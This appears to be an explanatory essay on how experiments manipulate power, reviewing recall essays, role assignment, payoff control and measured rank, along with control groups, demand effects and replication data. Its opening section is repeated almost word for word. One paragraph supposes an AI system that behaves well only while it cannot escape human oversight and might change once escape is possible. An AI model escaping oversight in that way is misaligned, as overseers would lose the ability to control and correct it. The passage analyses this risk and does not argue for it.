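# How experiments operationalize power: felt power, role assignment and resource control

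## What power means, and how researchers turn it into a procedure

Psychologists, economists and management researchers study whether having power over others changes people, for example by making them take more risks, listen less or cheat more than they otherwise would. Sturm and Antonakis (2015) note in their review, *Interpersonal Power*, that Plato already wanted to keep out of office anyone whom power would tempt into serving themselves. Experiments on the question are mostly recent, and researchers can't make a student a general or a chief executive for half an hour. To interpret their results, we therefore need to know what the experimenters actually changed.

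Experiments on power differ widely in what they change. In some, researchers gave a participant real control over what strangers would earn. In many more, they asked participants to write about a time when they had power over someone, then observed how they behaved in an unrelated task. Researchers report both kinds of results as effects of "power". Turning an abstract concept into a concrete procedure or measure is called operationalization, and it depends first on what researchers take the concept to be.

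### Three definitions

The most widely used definition comes from management research. Magee and Galinsky (2008), in *Social Hierarchy*, define power as asymmetric control over valued resources in social relations. Control is asymmetric when the weaker party depends more on the stronger one than the reverse, so the stronger party has less power if the weaker one can get the same resource elsewhere. The resource must also matter to someone. A manager who hands out places on a prestigious project has power only over the employees who want a place. Resources can be unpleasant too, so a person who decides who gets the tedious work also has power. An experimenter who starts from this definition would give one participant something that another wants, and might then vary how much the other wants it or whether someone else can supply it.

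*Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson, 2003) defines power by its effect on other people, as a relative capacity to modify their states by providing or withholding resources or administering punishments. The natural way to apply this definition in an experiment is to give a participant the means to reward and punish others, such as a bonus to award or a fine to impose. In the laboratory, this is nearly equivalent to Magee and Galinsky's definition, because pay is a resource and docking it changes someone's state.

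Sturm and Antonakis disagree with both. They collect 23 earlier definitions and extract three elements: discretion, means, and the enforcement of one's will. Only three of the 23 definitions contain all three elements. Their own definition is "having the discretion and the means to asymmetrically enforce one's will over others". Discretion is the range of actions open to the power holder. The means can be money or punishment, but also expertise or charisma, which is why they think "control over resources" is too narrow. A uniformed police officer who walks into a bar changes how people there behave without giving or withholding anything. A charismatic leader gets followers to gladly do things they would not otherwise do.

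The police officer is a fair counterexample, though arguably the officer does control something people care about, which is whether they get arrested. Another of their examples seems to me to make the concept too broad to be useful. If A has promised to help B and would hate to break her word, they count B as having power over A. By that definition, nearly everyone has power over nearly everyone they know, and it is hard to see what an experimenter could remove to create a group without power.

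## What power means, and how researchers turn it into a procedure

Psychologists, economists and management researchers study whether having power over others makes people take more risks, listen less or cheat more than they otherwise would. People have long suspected that power changes those who hold it. *Interpersonal Power*, a review of the field by Sturm and Antonakis (2015), points out that Plato wanted to keep out of office anyone whom power would tempt into serving themselves. Experiments on the question are mostly recent, and researchers can't turn a student into a general or a chief executive for a half-hour session. To interpret a finding that power changes people, we therefore need to know exactly what the experimenters changed.

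Some experiments on power gave participants real control over what strangers would earn. Many more asked participants to write about a time when they had power over someone, then observed how they behaved in an unrelated task. Researchers report the results of these quite different procedures as effects of "power". Turning an abstract concept into a concrete procedure or measure is called operationalization, and it depends first on what one takes the concept to be.

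### Three definitions

The most widely used definition of power comes from management research. Magee and Galinsky (2008), in *Social Hierarchy*, define it as asymmetric control over valued resources in social relations. Control is asymmetric when the weaker party needs the stronger one more than the reverse, so the stronger party has less power if the weaker one can get the same resource elsewhere. A resource is valued only if someone cares about it, so a manager who hands out places on a prestigious project has power only over the employees who want one. Resources can also be unpleasant, so a person who decides who gets the tedious work has power too. An experimenter using this definition would give one participant something that another wants, and might then vary how much the other wants it or whether there is a second supplier.

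*Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson, 2003) defines power by its effect on other people, as a relative capacity to modify their states by providing or withholding resources or by administering punishments. An experiment based on this definition would naturally give a participant the means to reward and punish, such as a bonus to award or a fine to impose. In the laboratory, this definition is nearly equivalent to Magee and Galinsky's, because pay is a resource and docking it changes somebody's state.

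Sturm and Antonakis find both definitions too narrow. They tabulate 23 earlier definitions and extract three elements: discretion, means, and enforcing one's will. Only three of the 23 contain all of these. They define power as "having the discretion and the means to asymmetrically enforce one's will over others". Discretion is the range of actions open to the power holder. The means can be money or punishment, but also expertise or charisma. A uniformed police officer who walks into a bar changes how people there behave without giving or withholding anything, and a charismatic leader gets followers to gladly do things they otherwise wouldn't have done.

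The police officer is a good counterexample, though one could reply that the officer does control whether people spend the night in a cell, which they care about. Another of their cases is that of A, who has promised to help B and cares too much about her word to break it. They argue that B therefore has power over A. This stretches the concept rather far, because nearly everyone would then have power over nearly everyone they know, and it is hard to see what an experimenter would take away to create a group without power.

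Discretion is the more useful addition. Two managers may control payrolls of the same size, but one has to follow a fixed pay scale while the other pays people what she likes. An experimenter can vary discretion directly by giving some participants two ways to divide the money and others ten. It therefore makes sense to define power by its common core, asymmetric control over resources or outcomes that others value, and to treat discretion as something that can vary among people who all have such control. This definition covers social power, or control over other people, which is distinct from personal power, or freedom from their control, though the two often occur together.

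### Status, authority, dominance and influence

Status, authority and dominance tend to accompany power, and a careless procedure will change them all at once. Status is the respect that other people give someone. Magee and Galinsky argue that it depends entirely on those people's perceptions, so an achievement that nobody notices adds nothing to it, whereas someone who controls a budget does so whether or not anyone admires it. An unpopular official who issues permits has power with little status, and a revered retired professor may have the reverse. Keltner and colleagues also distinguish power from authority, which is power that derives from an institutional role, and from dominance, which is behaviour aimed at getting power. Any of these can occur without the others.

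Influence is the concept researchers most often confuse with power. Magee and Galinsky object to defining power as a "capacity to influence" because, they argue, nobody can measure the capacity without measuring the influence. A study that defines power this way and then finds that powerful people are influential has only restated its definition. They would instead treat influence as a possible consequence of power, which lets researchers ask when power fails to produce it.

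Sturm and Antonakis cite work by Blader and Chen in which status was associated with treating others more fairly and power with treating them less fairly. The title of an in-press paper by Hadar, Simchon and colleagues, *Elevated power promotes prosocial behavior more than elevated status*, suggests that the contrast may not always run in that direction. Either way, making somebody "the boss" in an experiment can bring that person both control over resources and respect, so experimenters can't tell from the role alone which of the two led the boss to behave well or badly.

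### Four procedures

Most of the evidence comes from four procedures.

| Procedure | What it changes | What it leaves unchanged | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall task | Felt power: the sense of being powerful | What the participant can do to anyone | Participants write about a time they had power over someone, or someone had power over them |
| Role assignment | Title, and the behaviour that goes with it | Often, what the other person earns | One student plays the manager and another the subordinate |
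| Payoff control | What other people really receive | The participant's position outside the experiment | One participant divides lottery tickets among five others |
| Measured rank | Nothing: the researcher compares people who already differ | Whatever traits helped them to get their rank | A survey compares managers with the staff below them |

In *The problem of demand effects in power studies*, Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues (2021) use a design in which an allocator distributes lottery tickets to five receivers but cannot keep any, while an observer watches. The receivers and the observer have no say in the distribution. The allocator has structural power, which is control conferred by a position or the rules of the situation. A participant who writes an essay recalling a time they had power has only felt power. Khademi and colleagues caution against assuming that the two affect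 behaviour in the same way.

*Contextualizing social power research within organizational behavior*, a 2018 book chapter by Schaerer, Lee and colleagues, classes 54% of power manipulations as "experiential", chiefly the recall task. Another 31% are "structural", which covers both manager-and-subordinate roles and control over actual resources. Fewer than a third of the manipulations therefore changed anyone's position or resources, and the share that used real resources is unknown. The chapter draws on an earlier version of a review of 399 experiments, and Khademi and colleagues cite the 54% as that review's figure for "power priming". They count role-play as priming, but the chapter's 54% excludes assigned manager roles.

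### The missing comparison group

In *Low power individuals in social power research*, Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2018) collected the 399 experiments from 153 articles available by February 2015 and examined which groups each experiment compared. In 257 of them (64.4%), a high-power group was compared with a low-power group, with no third group. Only 68 (17%) included high-power, low-power and control groups. The remaining 74 compared a control group with one level of power, which was high in 71 of them.

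Suppose that powerful participants score 6 on a seven-point scale of risk-taking and powerless ones score 4. If ordinary people score 4, power made people bolder, but if they score 6, power did nothing and powerlessness made people timid. Researchers cannot tell which happened from a study with only the high-power and low-power groups. Yet they credited the difference to high power in 52.5% of such studies, and to low power in 6.2%. Schaerer and colleagues concede that some of this may be loose phrasing, since "power increases cheating" is a natural shorthand for "the high-power group cheated more". Still, the shorthand will lead readers to believe something that the study did not test.

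Schaerer and colleagues then ran an experiment to show that the problem is real. They recruited 900 people from one online pool, then ran a preregistered repeat with 900 from another. Participants described someone who reported to them at work, someone they reported to, or a colleague of equal standing. Half then rated how likely they would be to speak first in meetings with that person. The rest rated statements about using the person as a means to an end, which psychologists call objectification. All ratings were from 1 to 7.

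| Average rating | High power | Equal power | Low power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking first, first sample | 5.74 | 5.25 | 4.24 |
| Speaking first, second sample | 5.43 | 5.13 | 4.50 |
| Objectification, first sample | 4.54 | 3.93 | 4.43 |
| Objectification, second sample | 4.43 | 3.81 | 4.55 |

The groups ranked in the expected order on speaking first, but about two thirds of the gap between the high-power and low-power groups lay between the low-power and equal-power groups. Researchers who compared only high and low power would have concluded that power makes people speak up, when most of the difference came from subordinates keeping quiet. On objectification, people treated both their subordinates and their bosses more instrumentally than they treated their peers. Comparing high with low power would therefore have shown no difference, and comparing high power with equal power would have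 encouraged the false guess that the powerless objectify people less.

One reservation is that participants rated the same person they had just described. Employees approach their bosses when they need something, and participants who reported this honestly would produce the same pattern even if their state of mind had not changed. This weakens the experiment as evidence about the psychology of low power, but it does not justify the two-group design.

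Researchers who add a control group must choose among several kinds. Some give the control group no task, and others ask its members to describe a trip to the supermarket. Schaerer and colleagues generally prefer a relationship between equals, or a middling position in a hierarchy, because an essay about a boss or a subordinate is also about a relationship, unlike an essay about a supermarket trip. Equality is also common in everyday life. In a diary study by Smith and Hofmann, which Schaerer and colleagues cite, 76.3% of 2,502 everyday interactions involved no difference in power. But Schaerer and colleagues observe in the chapter that laboratory participants may feel fairly powerless even before the manipulation, because an experimenter instructs, watches and pays them.

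### Does the procedure change what its name promises?

Construct validity is the degree to which a procedure or measure captures the concept it is named after. Suppose that writing about a time they had power also improves people's mood. If they then take more risks, the result may be an effect of mood rather than power. People may also recall different kinds of power, such as a parent controlling a child's schedule or a manager dividing a budget, and these memories may affect them differently.

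Social psychologists do not often test whether a manipulation changes what it is meant to change. Chester and Lasko examined 348 experimental manipulations from a leading journal, the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?*, a later paper on a related topic, reports that only a third of these came with a manipulation check and 48% relied on face validity alone, which means that the procedure looked right to the people who devised it. Chester and Lasko's own summary puts the second figure lower, at roughly two fifths. Their sample covers social psychology in general, so it gives no rate for power research in particular.

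A manipulation check measures whether a procedure changed what it was meant to change. After a recall task, researchers usually ask participants how powerful they feel. Schaerer and colleagues did this, and the ratings in their first sample differed as intended, at 5.75 for high power, 5.08 for equals and 4.33 for low power. But they asked how powerful participants felt in the relationship they had described. A supervisor who described a subordinate would report having power over that person whether or not writing the essay changed how powerful she felt at the time. *What do we manipulate* makes the same criticism of manipulation checks in general, that they may show participants remembered the right kind of event without showing whether the memory affected them.

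The timing of a check also matters. *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* treats the check as one of several obtrusive measures that can cause problems when they come between the manipulation and the outcome. A participant who has just answered eight questions about feeling powerful can probably guess what the study is about. This leads to demand effects, which are changes in behaviour caused by participants' guesses about what the researcher expects. For example, a participant who writes about having power over a colleague and is then asked whether she would take a gamble can easily guess the expected answer. If the gamble is hypothetical, she loses nothing by giving it.

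Beliefs about how powerful people ought to behave can even reverse a result. The chapter by Schaerer and colleagues describes studies by Rucker, Hu and Galinsky in which the powerless processed information more carefully than the powerful when participants focused on the experience of power, but less carefully when participants focused on what people expect of the powerful. Khademi and colleagues argue that giving participants real control over resources avoids much of this problem, because the instructions need not mention power and the difference in control exists whether or not anyone asks about it.

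Finally, there is the question of how large an effect is. Studies use different scales, so researchers divide the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

In Schaerer and colleagues' first sample the high-power group scored 4.54 on objectification and the equal-power group 3.93. The difference is 0.61, the spread about 0.85, and d is therefore 0.71. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the high-power group then scores above roughly three quarters of the control group, with a great deal of overlap left between the two. (The statistic g is the same thing with a correction for small samples.)

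A standardized effect still depends on the comparison group. For speaking first in the same sample, d is 0.46 when the high-power group is compared with equals and 1.12 when it is compared with the low-power group, even though the high-power participants and their answers are the same. Anyone comparing the "effect of power" across studies has to check which comparison group each study used.

### Approach-inhibition theory

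Much of this experimental work tests or starts from a single theory. Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson proposed that power brings rewards and freedom and so activates approach, which Guinote describes as the energizing of behaviour towards things a person wants, while lack of power brings threat and constraint and activates inhibition. The theory therefore predicts that the powerful will feel better, notice rewards, act sooner and treat other people more as means to their own ends. *Power, Approach and Inhibition*, an earlier working paper by Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson (2000), links reduced power to negative feelings, attention to threat and to other people's interests, careful reasoning, and inhibited social behaviour. The theory was published in the same year as the recall task, and according to the chapter by Schaerer and colleagues, the two together set off the boom in the field.

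The weak point of the approach-inhibition theory is its symmetry. Research on the approach and inhibition systems treats them as separate structures in the nervous system, so one can become active without the other becoming less active, and a finding about high power does not automatically imply anything about low power. The objectification results are awkward for the theory for this reason, though speaking first fits it well enough. By 2025 there was enough evidence for a meta-analysis, Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues' *The approach-inhibition theory of power*, but pooling studies does not by itself establish what their procedures changed.

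### Options and dispositions

Power can change a person's options, meaning what she can do and what would follow from it, or her dispositions, meaning what she is inclined to do when her options stay the same. Suppose a shop assistant gets the key to the safe and takes money from it a month later. If she would have taken it long ago given the chance, the key changed her options. But she may have been honest when she got the key, and her dispositions changed because having it altered how she thought about the owner and what she was entitled to.

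The distinction matters for an AI system that has behaved well only while it could not escape human oversight. A real chance of escape would give it a new option even if nothing else about it changed. If having that power also changed its dispositions, its good behaviour under oversight would be even weaker evidence of how it would act once it could escape, because that behaviour came before the change.

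Tost (2015), in *When, why, and how do powerholders "feel the power"?*, separates structural from psychological power and asks how one leads to the other. Schabram, Myers and Hardin (2024), in *Manipulation in Organizational Research*, distinguish treatments, which vary the thing the researcher wants to study, from primes, which serve only to produce a state the researcher wants to study. For example, having participants write an essay about a former subordinate is a prime, whereas giving them control over somebody's wages is a treatment if the study is about wages and who sets them.

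The four procedures differ in how well they can test the two explanations. After a recall task, everyone faces the same choices, so a difference in behaviour has to come from a changed disposition or from a demand effect. Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee (2003) introduced the task in *From power to action* and attributed the difference to disposition. They concluded that power is also a structure in the mind, which a cue can activate, and that having power in one context can lead to action in an unrelated one. Payoff control changes the participants' options. A participant who can take other people's money, and does, may have been just as greedy beforehand, and the control group never had the opportunity. To find a changed disposition, the experimenter has to add a second task in which both groups face the same choices. Role assignment can change disposition, options or both, depending on whether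 the "manager" really decides anything.

Sturm and Antonakis also describe power as something that frees people to express themselves. This is a change in people's options rather than their character, because they already had the wish and power made it easier to act on. Measured rank is also harder to interpret because people who want power for bad reasons may work harder to get it. Managers who behave worse than their staff may therefore have behaved that way before they were promoted.

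## Recalling or imagining power

The recall task requires only a pen, a sheet of paper and a few minutes, and Sturm and Antonakis attribute its popularity to how little it requires. *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* (Lammers, Dubois and colleagues, 2017) describes it as arguably the most used manipulation of power in social psychology. Much of what psychologists report about "the powerful" therefore comes from people who recalled having power but held none during the experiment.

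### The essay and the theory behind it

Galinsky and colleagues gave each participant a sheet with 19 blank lines. They asked participants in the high-power group to describe a particular incident in which they had power over someone else, including what happened and how it felt. The researchers defined power as controlling whether another person could get something they wanted, or being in a position to evaluate that person. Participants in the low-power group described an incident in which someone else had this kind of power over them. When there was a neutral group, its members described the previous day.

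The experimenter then separates the essay from the behaviour she wants to observe by presenting what follows as a different task. Participants may walk to another room or turn to a new page in a packet. This break is essential because the experiment tests whether the memory affects behaviour in a situation where the remembered power is irrelevant. For example, a participant might recall supervising children at a summer camp and then encounter an electric fan, over which that role gives no special authority.

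Participants choose which memory to write about. When a coder sorted the essays from two of the experiments, 18.5% described a manager and a subordinate, 13.6% a parent and a child, and 12.3% peers. Others involved police officers, sports coaches or customer service. Two people in the same experimental group may therefore have been thinking about very different situations.

Galinsky and colleagues assume that nearly everyone has had power over somebody. They argue that people who have had this experience store the idea of power in memory together with the tendencies that went with it, such as acting quickly and deliberating less. Anything that activates the idea will then activate the tendencies too, even in a new setting, which psychologists call priming.

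Such priming might work in two ways. In conceptual priming, one idea activates related ideas, as reading "doctor" makes it easier to recognise "nurse". In mind-set priming, a way of thinking that someone has just used carries over to the next task. Galinsky and colleagues adapted their essay task from a mind-set priming study by Gollwitzer, Heckhausen and Steller, in which some people weighed up a personal problem and others planned how to carry out a project. All then completed unfinished fairy tales. The planners tended to have their heroes rush into action, while the others had theirs consider their options or ask for advice.

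Galinsky and colleagues suspect that the power essay also works by changing how people think. High-power essays contained no more words such as "authority" and "influence" than low-power essays did, and the number of such words did not predict behaviour. This makes it unlikely that exposure to such words alone produced the results. The finding is weak evidence for any particular alternative, though, because an essay about having a domineering boss will use the same vocabulary as an essay about being one.

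They also had a practical reason for using essays. They worried that the participants they had made managers in their first experiment might have acted boldly because they thought the job required it, or because planning the work left them little attention for anything else. Essay writers have no job, and both groups have the same amount to write.

### The fan and the shared fund

In their second experiment, Galinsky and colleagues placed a fan on the desk, blowing straight at the participant's chair. Nobody told participants whether they could touch it, and a discreetly placed camera recorded whether they moved it, turned it off or unplugged it. The researchers had usable data for 59 students. Of the 26 who had written high-power essays, 18 took one of these actions (69%), compared with 14 of the 33 who had written low-power essays (42%). The result is fragile, because the difference would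 have missed the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance if one more high-power student had left the fan alone.

When they reached the room with the fan, high-power participants also divided tickets for a $300 restaurant lottery between themselves and another participant, while low-power participants predicted how the other person would divide them. The researchers added this step to reinforce the essay, but it is a form of payoff control, so the experiment's results cannot be attributed to remembering alone. The experiment also had no neutral group.

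The third experiment fixed both problems. In it, 155 business students wrote high-power, low-power or neutral essays, and the essay was the only manipulation of power. The students then played one of two games for points that improved their chances of winning a restaurant voucher. In the taking game, they shared a pool of 1,000 points, and each could take up to 10 points in each of two rounds. If the pool ran out, nobody could win. In the giving game, the pool began 1,000 points in debt. Each student received 10 points a round and chose how many to return, and nobody could win unless the group cleared the debt.

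| Average points taken or given per round (maximum 10) | High power | Neutral | Low power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both games together | 6.31 | 5.39 | 5.06 |
| Giving game | 5.38 | 4.14 | 3.84 |
| Taking game | 7.20 | 6.70 | 6.33 |

Across the two games, the high-power group differed significantly from both other groups (d was about 0.4 against the neutral group), while the neutral and low-power groups did not differ significantly from each other. These results suggest that remembering power made people more active and that remembering powerlessness had little effect.

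Galinsky and colleagues concluded that power leads to action whether the action helps or harms others, but the evidence for harmful action is thin. When the games were analyzed separately, power had a significant effect in the giving game but not in the taking game (p = .28). The researchers also did not find that the effect differed between the games. The data from the 155 students are therefore compatible with power increasing action in general, and also with power mostly increasing generosity.

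They also considered whether high-power essays simply described more action, which might have prompted more action later. The essays did describe more action, but in the fan experiment, participants whose essays described more action were less likely to touch the fan, after controlling for how much power the essay described. This answers the objection fairly well. It does not show that feeling powerful was the cause, because the coder's power scores separated the two groups so sharply that they indicated almost nothing beyond which instructions each participant had received.

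### Imagined roles and word puzzles

Some researchers replace the memory with an imagined role, asking participants to picture themselves as a boss or an employee. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, wrote scenarios to suit their student participants. High-power participants imagined living in a large flat and choosing a new flatmate from several applicants, for whom they drew up requirements. Low-power participants imagined urgently needing a room and applying for one in an unattractive flat. In a second scenario, participants imagined either hiring for a job or applying for one.

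These scenarios changed people's ratings of how powerful they felt. In a pilot test of the flat-share scenario with 57 people, the high-power group averaged 4.80 on a seven-point scale and the low-power group 3.54 (d = 1.25). The difference was larger in the job scenario's pilot (d = 1.61). However, the low-power groups imagined being short of housing or money as well as having no say, and there was no neutral group, so some of the difference may reflect the unpleasantness of needing a room.

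Other researchers use word puzzles. *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)* (Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues, 2015) used a word search devised by Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh. In the power version, six of the ten hidden words concern power, including "boss", "executive" and "control", and the other four are neutral, such as "coffee". In the control version, all ten are neutral. In another puzzle, people unscramble sentences, some of which contain words about power. Researchers call these puzzles semantic priming and the essay episodic priming. *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* (Imada, Hopthrow and Zibell) used both.

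Körner and colleagues tried a scrambled-sentence puzzle before settling on their scenarios, and it did not make people feel more powerful. In this pretest of about 70 people, the high-power group averaged slightly lower (4.46) than the low-power group (4.57). Advocates of such puzzles could reply that they are supposed to work without people noticing any change in how they feel, but researchers then need another way to establish that the puzzle has activated power rather than something else or nothing. Caution is also warranted because other researchers have questioned how well priming results replicate in general, and a large study of "power posing", in which people adopt expansive postures, failed to reproduce some of the original effects.

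### What the essay changes

Burgmer and Englich reported that people who recalled having power became much better at putting golf balls (d = 0.71). Cusack and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger samples, and also tested people on tracing figures in a mirror image and making words from a set of letters. Across their four experiments on motor skill, with 603 participants, the effect was only d = 0.09, and the data were consistent with no effect.

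Their manipulation checks are more informative here than the golf results. In four of the five experiments, participants wrote either a power essay or an account of an ordinary interaction from the day before. Raters who did not know the hypothesis scored how much power the writer had in the story, and the writers reported how much they had felt in charge of the situation.

| Experiment | Raters' score, 1 to 8 (power v control) | Writers' own score, 1 to 5 (power v control) |
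|---|---|---|
| 1. Golf | 5.43 v 1.25 | 3.53 v 3.27 |
| 2. Golf from further away | 5.19 v 1.71 | 3.94 v 3.23 |
| 3. Mirror tracing, online | 5.95 v 1.12 | 3.68 v 3.01 |
| 5. Making words | 5.35 v 1.25 | 3.59 v 3.57 |

In Experiment 5, raters saw a very large difference between the essays, but the writers reported almost none. This doesn't show that the task left the writers' feelings unchanged, because they were asked how in charge they had felt during the remembered event, not how they felt after writing about it. Someone who described lunch with a friend may well have felt in charge at the time, even though a rater would find no power in the essay. Writers in Experiments 2 and 3 did report a clear difference.

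The table does establish that raters' scores are a poor substitute for asking the participant. Across the four experiments, the two measures correlated at only 0.22. Many studies, including the original one by Galinsky and colleagues, used raters' scores as their manipulation check, but these scores confirm only that participants followed the instructions.

Cusack and colleagues do not think their weak self-reports mean that the manipulation failed. They had mistakenly used a five-point scale instead of the original nine-point one, and they asked the question after the performance task. In earlier studies, where participants answered immediately after the essay, the difference between groups was very large (d = 2.5). It was 0.7 in Burgmer and Englich's golf study, where the question came later, and 0.4 in their own. Perhaps the memory's effect fades within minutes, or perhaps people who have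 just finished writing about power give the answer that obviously fits their essay. Either would be a concern for a procedure that is supposed to influence a later, unrelated task.

The differences in performance did not match the differences in either measure of power. Performance differed most in the harder golf task, where the raters' scores differed least. It also differed in the word-making task, where the writers' scores did not differ at all. Cusack and colleagues suggest that people may simply have found the power essay a little more engaging than an account of yesterday.

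Memories of power may also differ from other memories in ways unrelated to power. The best evidence comes from a closely related task, in which people recall having or lacking control over a situation. For *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?*, coders read 627 such essays by students. Among memories of having control, 97% ended well, compared with 21% of memories of lacking it. The low-control essays also contained more failure and more references to emotion. Although the instructions were meant to evoke helplessness, 34% of these essays described someone actively trying to deal with the situation.

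The same researchers compared this task with a version that asked only for positive events, in a further experiment with 506 adults in Poland. In the ordinary version, recalling a lack of control worsened people's mood and made the task more tiring. The positive version largely removed the emotional differences, but it also no longer affected how much control people felt they had over their lives. If this holds more widely, researchers may find it hard to remove the emotion from such memories without also removing the effect on felt control that they want to study.

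Control over one's own life is different from power over other people, so these figures do not apply directly to power. The evidence on power and emotion is more mixed. Galinsky and colleagues found no significant difference in mood in the shared-fund experiment, though they measured it with a single question after the game. *Effects of Participant Displeasure on the Social-Psychological Study of Power* (2019) found that recalling high power did not improve online workers' emotions as expected, and that the task was a less effective manipulation than an alternative. Apparently many of these workers dislike writing the essays. The low-power essay seems more likely than the high-power one to have emotional side effects, which is another reason to include a neutral group.

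### When the memory is hard to retrieve

A person asked to recall a time when they had power may think of one immediately, or may search for a while and settle for a weak example. Lammers and colleagues suspected that this ease of recall would matter because Schwarz and colleagues had found that people who had to list twelve examples of their own assertiveness rated themselves as less assertive than people who listed six. Those who listed twelve had produced more evidence, but they seem to have taken the difficulty of finding it as a sign that they were not very assertive.

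In three experiments, Lammers and colleagues had participants write the usual high-power or low-power essay, answer a question about themselves or an imagined situation, and then rate how easy the memory had been to retrieve. The table shows how far the high-power group exceeded the low-power group among people who found retrieval relatively easy (one standard deviation above the average) and relatively hard (one standard deviation below).

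| Outcome | Participants | Easy to retrieve | Hard to retrieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 97 | +1.17 | −0.05 |
| Delay in obeying a landlord who asks them to move out (1 to 10) | 146 | +1.65 | −1.05 |
| Acceptability of speeding when late (1 to 7) | 100 | +1.34 | −0.70 |

Recalling power had its expected effect only when the memory came easily. When the memory was hard to retrieve, the effect seems to have disappeared rather than reversed, since the two apparent reversals in the last column were not statistically significant.

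People who recall such memories easily might differ in other ways, such as having more power in real life. So in a fourth experiment, Lammers and colleagues randomly assigned 202 people to recall either two experiences or eight. The high-power group was far more confident than the low-power group after recalling two (5.26 against 4.09, d = 1.03), but the groups were nearly equal after recalling eight (4.76 against 4.62).

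This result fits the original theory poorly. If remembering power works by activating tendencies stored with the memory, eight memories should activate them at least as strongly as two. The result makes more sense if participants partly judge how powerful they are by how easily the memories come to mind.

Lammers and colleagues use their findings to explain why some replications fail, suggesting that participants such as prisoners or low-paid workers might struggle to recall a time when they had power. This is possible, but participants in their first three experiments rated the ease of recall above 5 out of 7 on average, and two of those experiments still showed no significant overall difference between the high-power and low-power groups. A researcher who hadn't measured ease would have recorded both as failures.

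### Whether the essay gives the game away

Sturm and Antonakis have a more basic objection. They imagine that Subject A writes about a time when she had power, while Subject B writes about what he did yesterday. Both then face a hypothetical decision related to power, such as whether to act selfishly. Subject A can probably tell what the experiment is about. Having just described herself as powerful, she may choose what she thinks a powerful person would choose. Subject B has no such cue. If A then chooses more selfishly than B, we cannot tell whether power made her selfish or whether she was playing the part.

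Random assignment cannot separate the two effects, because everyone in the high-power group receives the clue and nobody in the neutral group does. A larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of the two combined.

Cusack and colleagues provide some evidence on how often people guess the purpose of the essay. At the end of their online mirror-tracing experiment, they asked participants what they thought the hypothesis was. Among those who remained after exclusions for other reasons, such as knowing the task from earlier studies, 10 of 76 in the power group mentioned power or control in connection with performance, compared with 1 of 84 in the control group. Few participants made this connection, but most who did were in the power group, as Sturm and Antonakis would predict. In the experiment that used the word search, none of the remaining 312 participants guessed the hypothesis.

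Participants who guess the hypothesis can bias some outcomes more than others. Someone who guesses that power is supposed to increase confidence can simply report more confidence, but guessing that it is supposed to improve putting will not make them putt better. Sturm and Antonakis expect less of a problem with purely cognitive tasks. The large effect on confidence in the two-memory experiment and the tiny effect on motor skill fit this pattern, though these studies differ in many other ways.

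In a similar case, Körner and colleagues asked people to rate how well they understood things like zips, write an explanation, and then rate their understanding again. People usually lower their rating after trying to explain. In the first study, the drop was somewhat larger among those who had imagined having power. In the second, the job scenario had a very large effect on felt power (d = 2.25) but no detectable effect on the drop. This could be because it is hard for participants to guess how power is supposed to change these ratings, but it may also be that power doesn't affect them.

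The fan result is the best evidence against the demand explanation. The experimenter never asked about the fan, it had no obvious connection to the essay, and according to Galinsky and colleagues, no participant voiced suspicion that the two were related. However, the result was close to the significance threshold, which makes it weaker evidence. Galinsky and colleagues also doubted that people acting out an idea of power would both take more and give more in the shared-fund games. That argument depends on the taking result, which was not significant on its own, and a student playing the responsible leader might well have given more.

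Lammers and colleagues reply to Sturm and Antonakis that participants who had to recall eight experiences of power had the strongest hint about the topic, yet showed the weakest effect. This counts against the simplest version of the demand explanation, in which more hints always produce a larger effect. However, two memories may be enough to reveal the topic, and people who have just struggled to recall eight may be too irritated to do what they think the experimenter wants. It would be useful to see the same result for behaviour that participants did not know was being observed.

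Sturm and Antonakis recommend primes whose purpose participants are less likely to guess, such as the word puzzles or having people sit in a high-status person's chair instead of an ordinary one. But as the scrambled-sentence pretest showed, these primes may not make anyone feel powerful. Hiding the purpose from participants is also not always enough, because an experimenter who knows the hypothesis and who is in which group may unintentionally treat the groups differently. The Association for Psychological Science's *Experimenters' Expectations May Shape Priming Results* describes five experiments on power primes in which Gilder and Heerey examined this possibility.

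They also recommend running the manipulation check on a separate sample. One group goes through the procedure and rates how powerful they feel, while another goes through it and does the outcome task without being asked that question. Körner and colleagues first tested their scenarios on separate samples, hiding the four items about power among sixteen about other feelings. They still asked about power in the main studies, again among filler items. With a separate check, the question can't reveal the study's purpose to people doing the outcome task, but they can still guess it from the essay or scenario. People in the separate sample can also guess the desired answer. In *Power Manipulation Methods and Demand Effects*, Khademi (2020) describes a direct test of these concerns with 1,632 people.

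Researchers sometimes want to study felt power itself. Suppose a careers adviser wants to know whether nervous applicants should spend five minutes before an interview writing about a time when they were in charge. The essay is the treatment the adviser wants to test, so it doesn't matter that the applicants have no real power over the interviewer. Demand effects remain a concern, but having the interviewer score applicants without knowing which essay each one wrote can address much of it.

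Körner and colleagues argue more broadly that most psychological research treats power as a perception, that felt and structural power are usually highly correlated, and that results about one should therefore apply to the other in organizations. I find this much less convincing. Thermometer readings are highly correlated with room temperature, but holding a match to a thermometer does not warm the room. Similarly, even if managers usually feel powerful, making someone feel powerful may not reproduce the effects of becoming a manager.

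### What can be learned when nobody's options change

The recall task leaves everyone with the same options. Every participant in the fan experiment could reach the switch, and everyone in the taking game could take up to 10 points. Researchers can also assign the essays at random, because nearly anyone can write either one.

A convincing positive result would therefore show that thinking about power can change what people are inclined to do. It would require a neutral group, an outcome that participants can't easily connect with the essay, and preferably real consequences. The shared-fund experiment has a neutral group and, through its lottery, modest real consequences. Answers to the landlord and speeding questions have no real consequences.

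Even then, the result would not show what people do with power once they have it. Nobody in these experiments depends on the participant who writes the essay. She may remember controlling an employee's holidays, but she cannot grant or refuse anyone a holiday during the experiment. Researchers can observe whether she becomes more willing to switch off a fan, but not whether she would exploit someone who could not refuse her.

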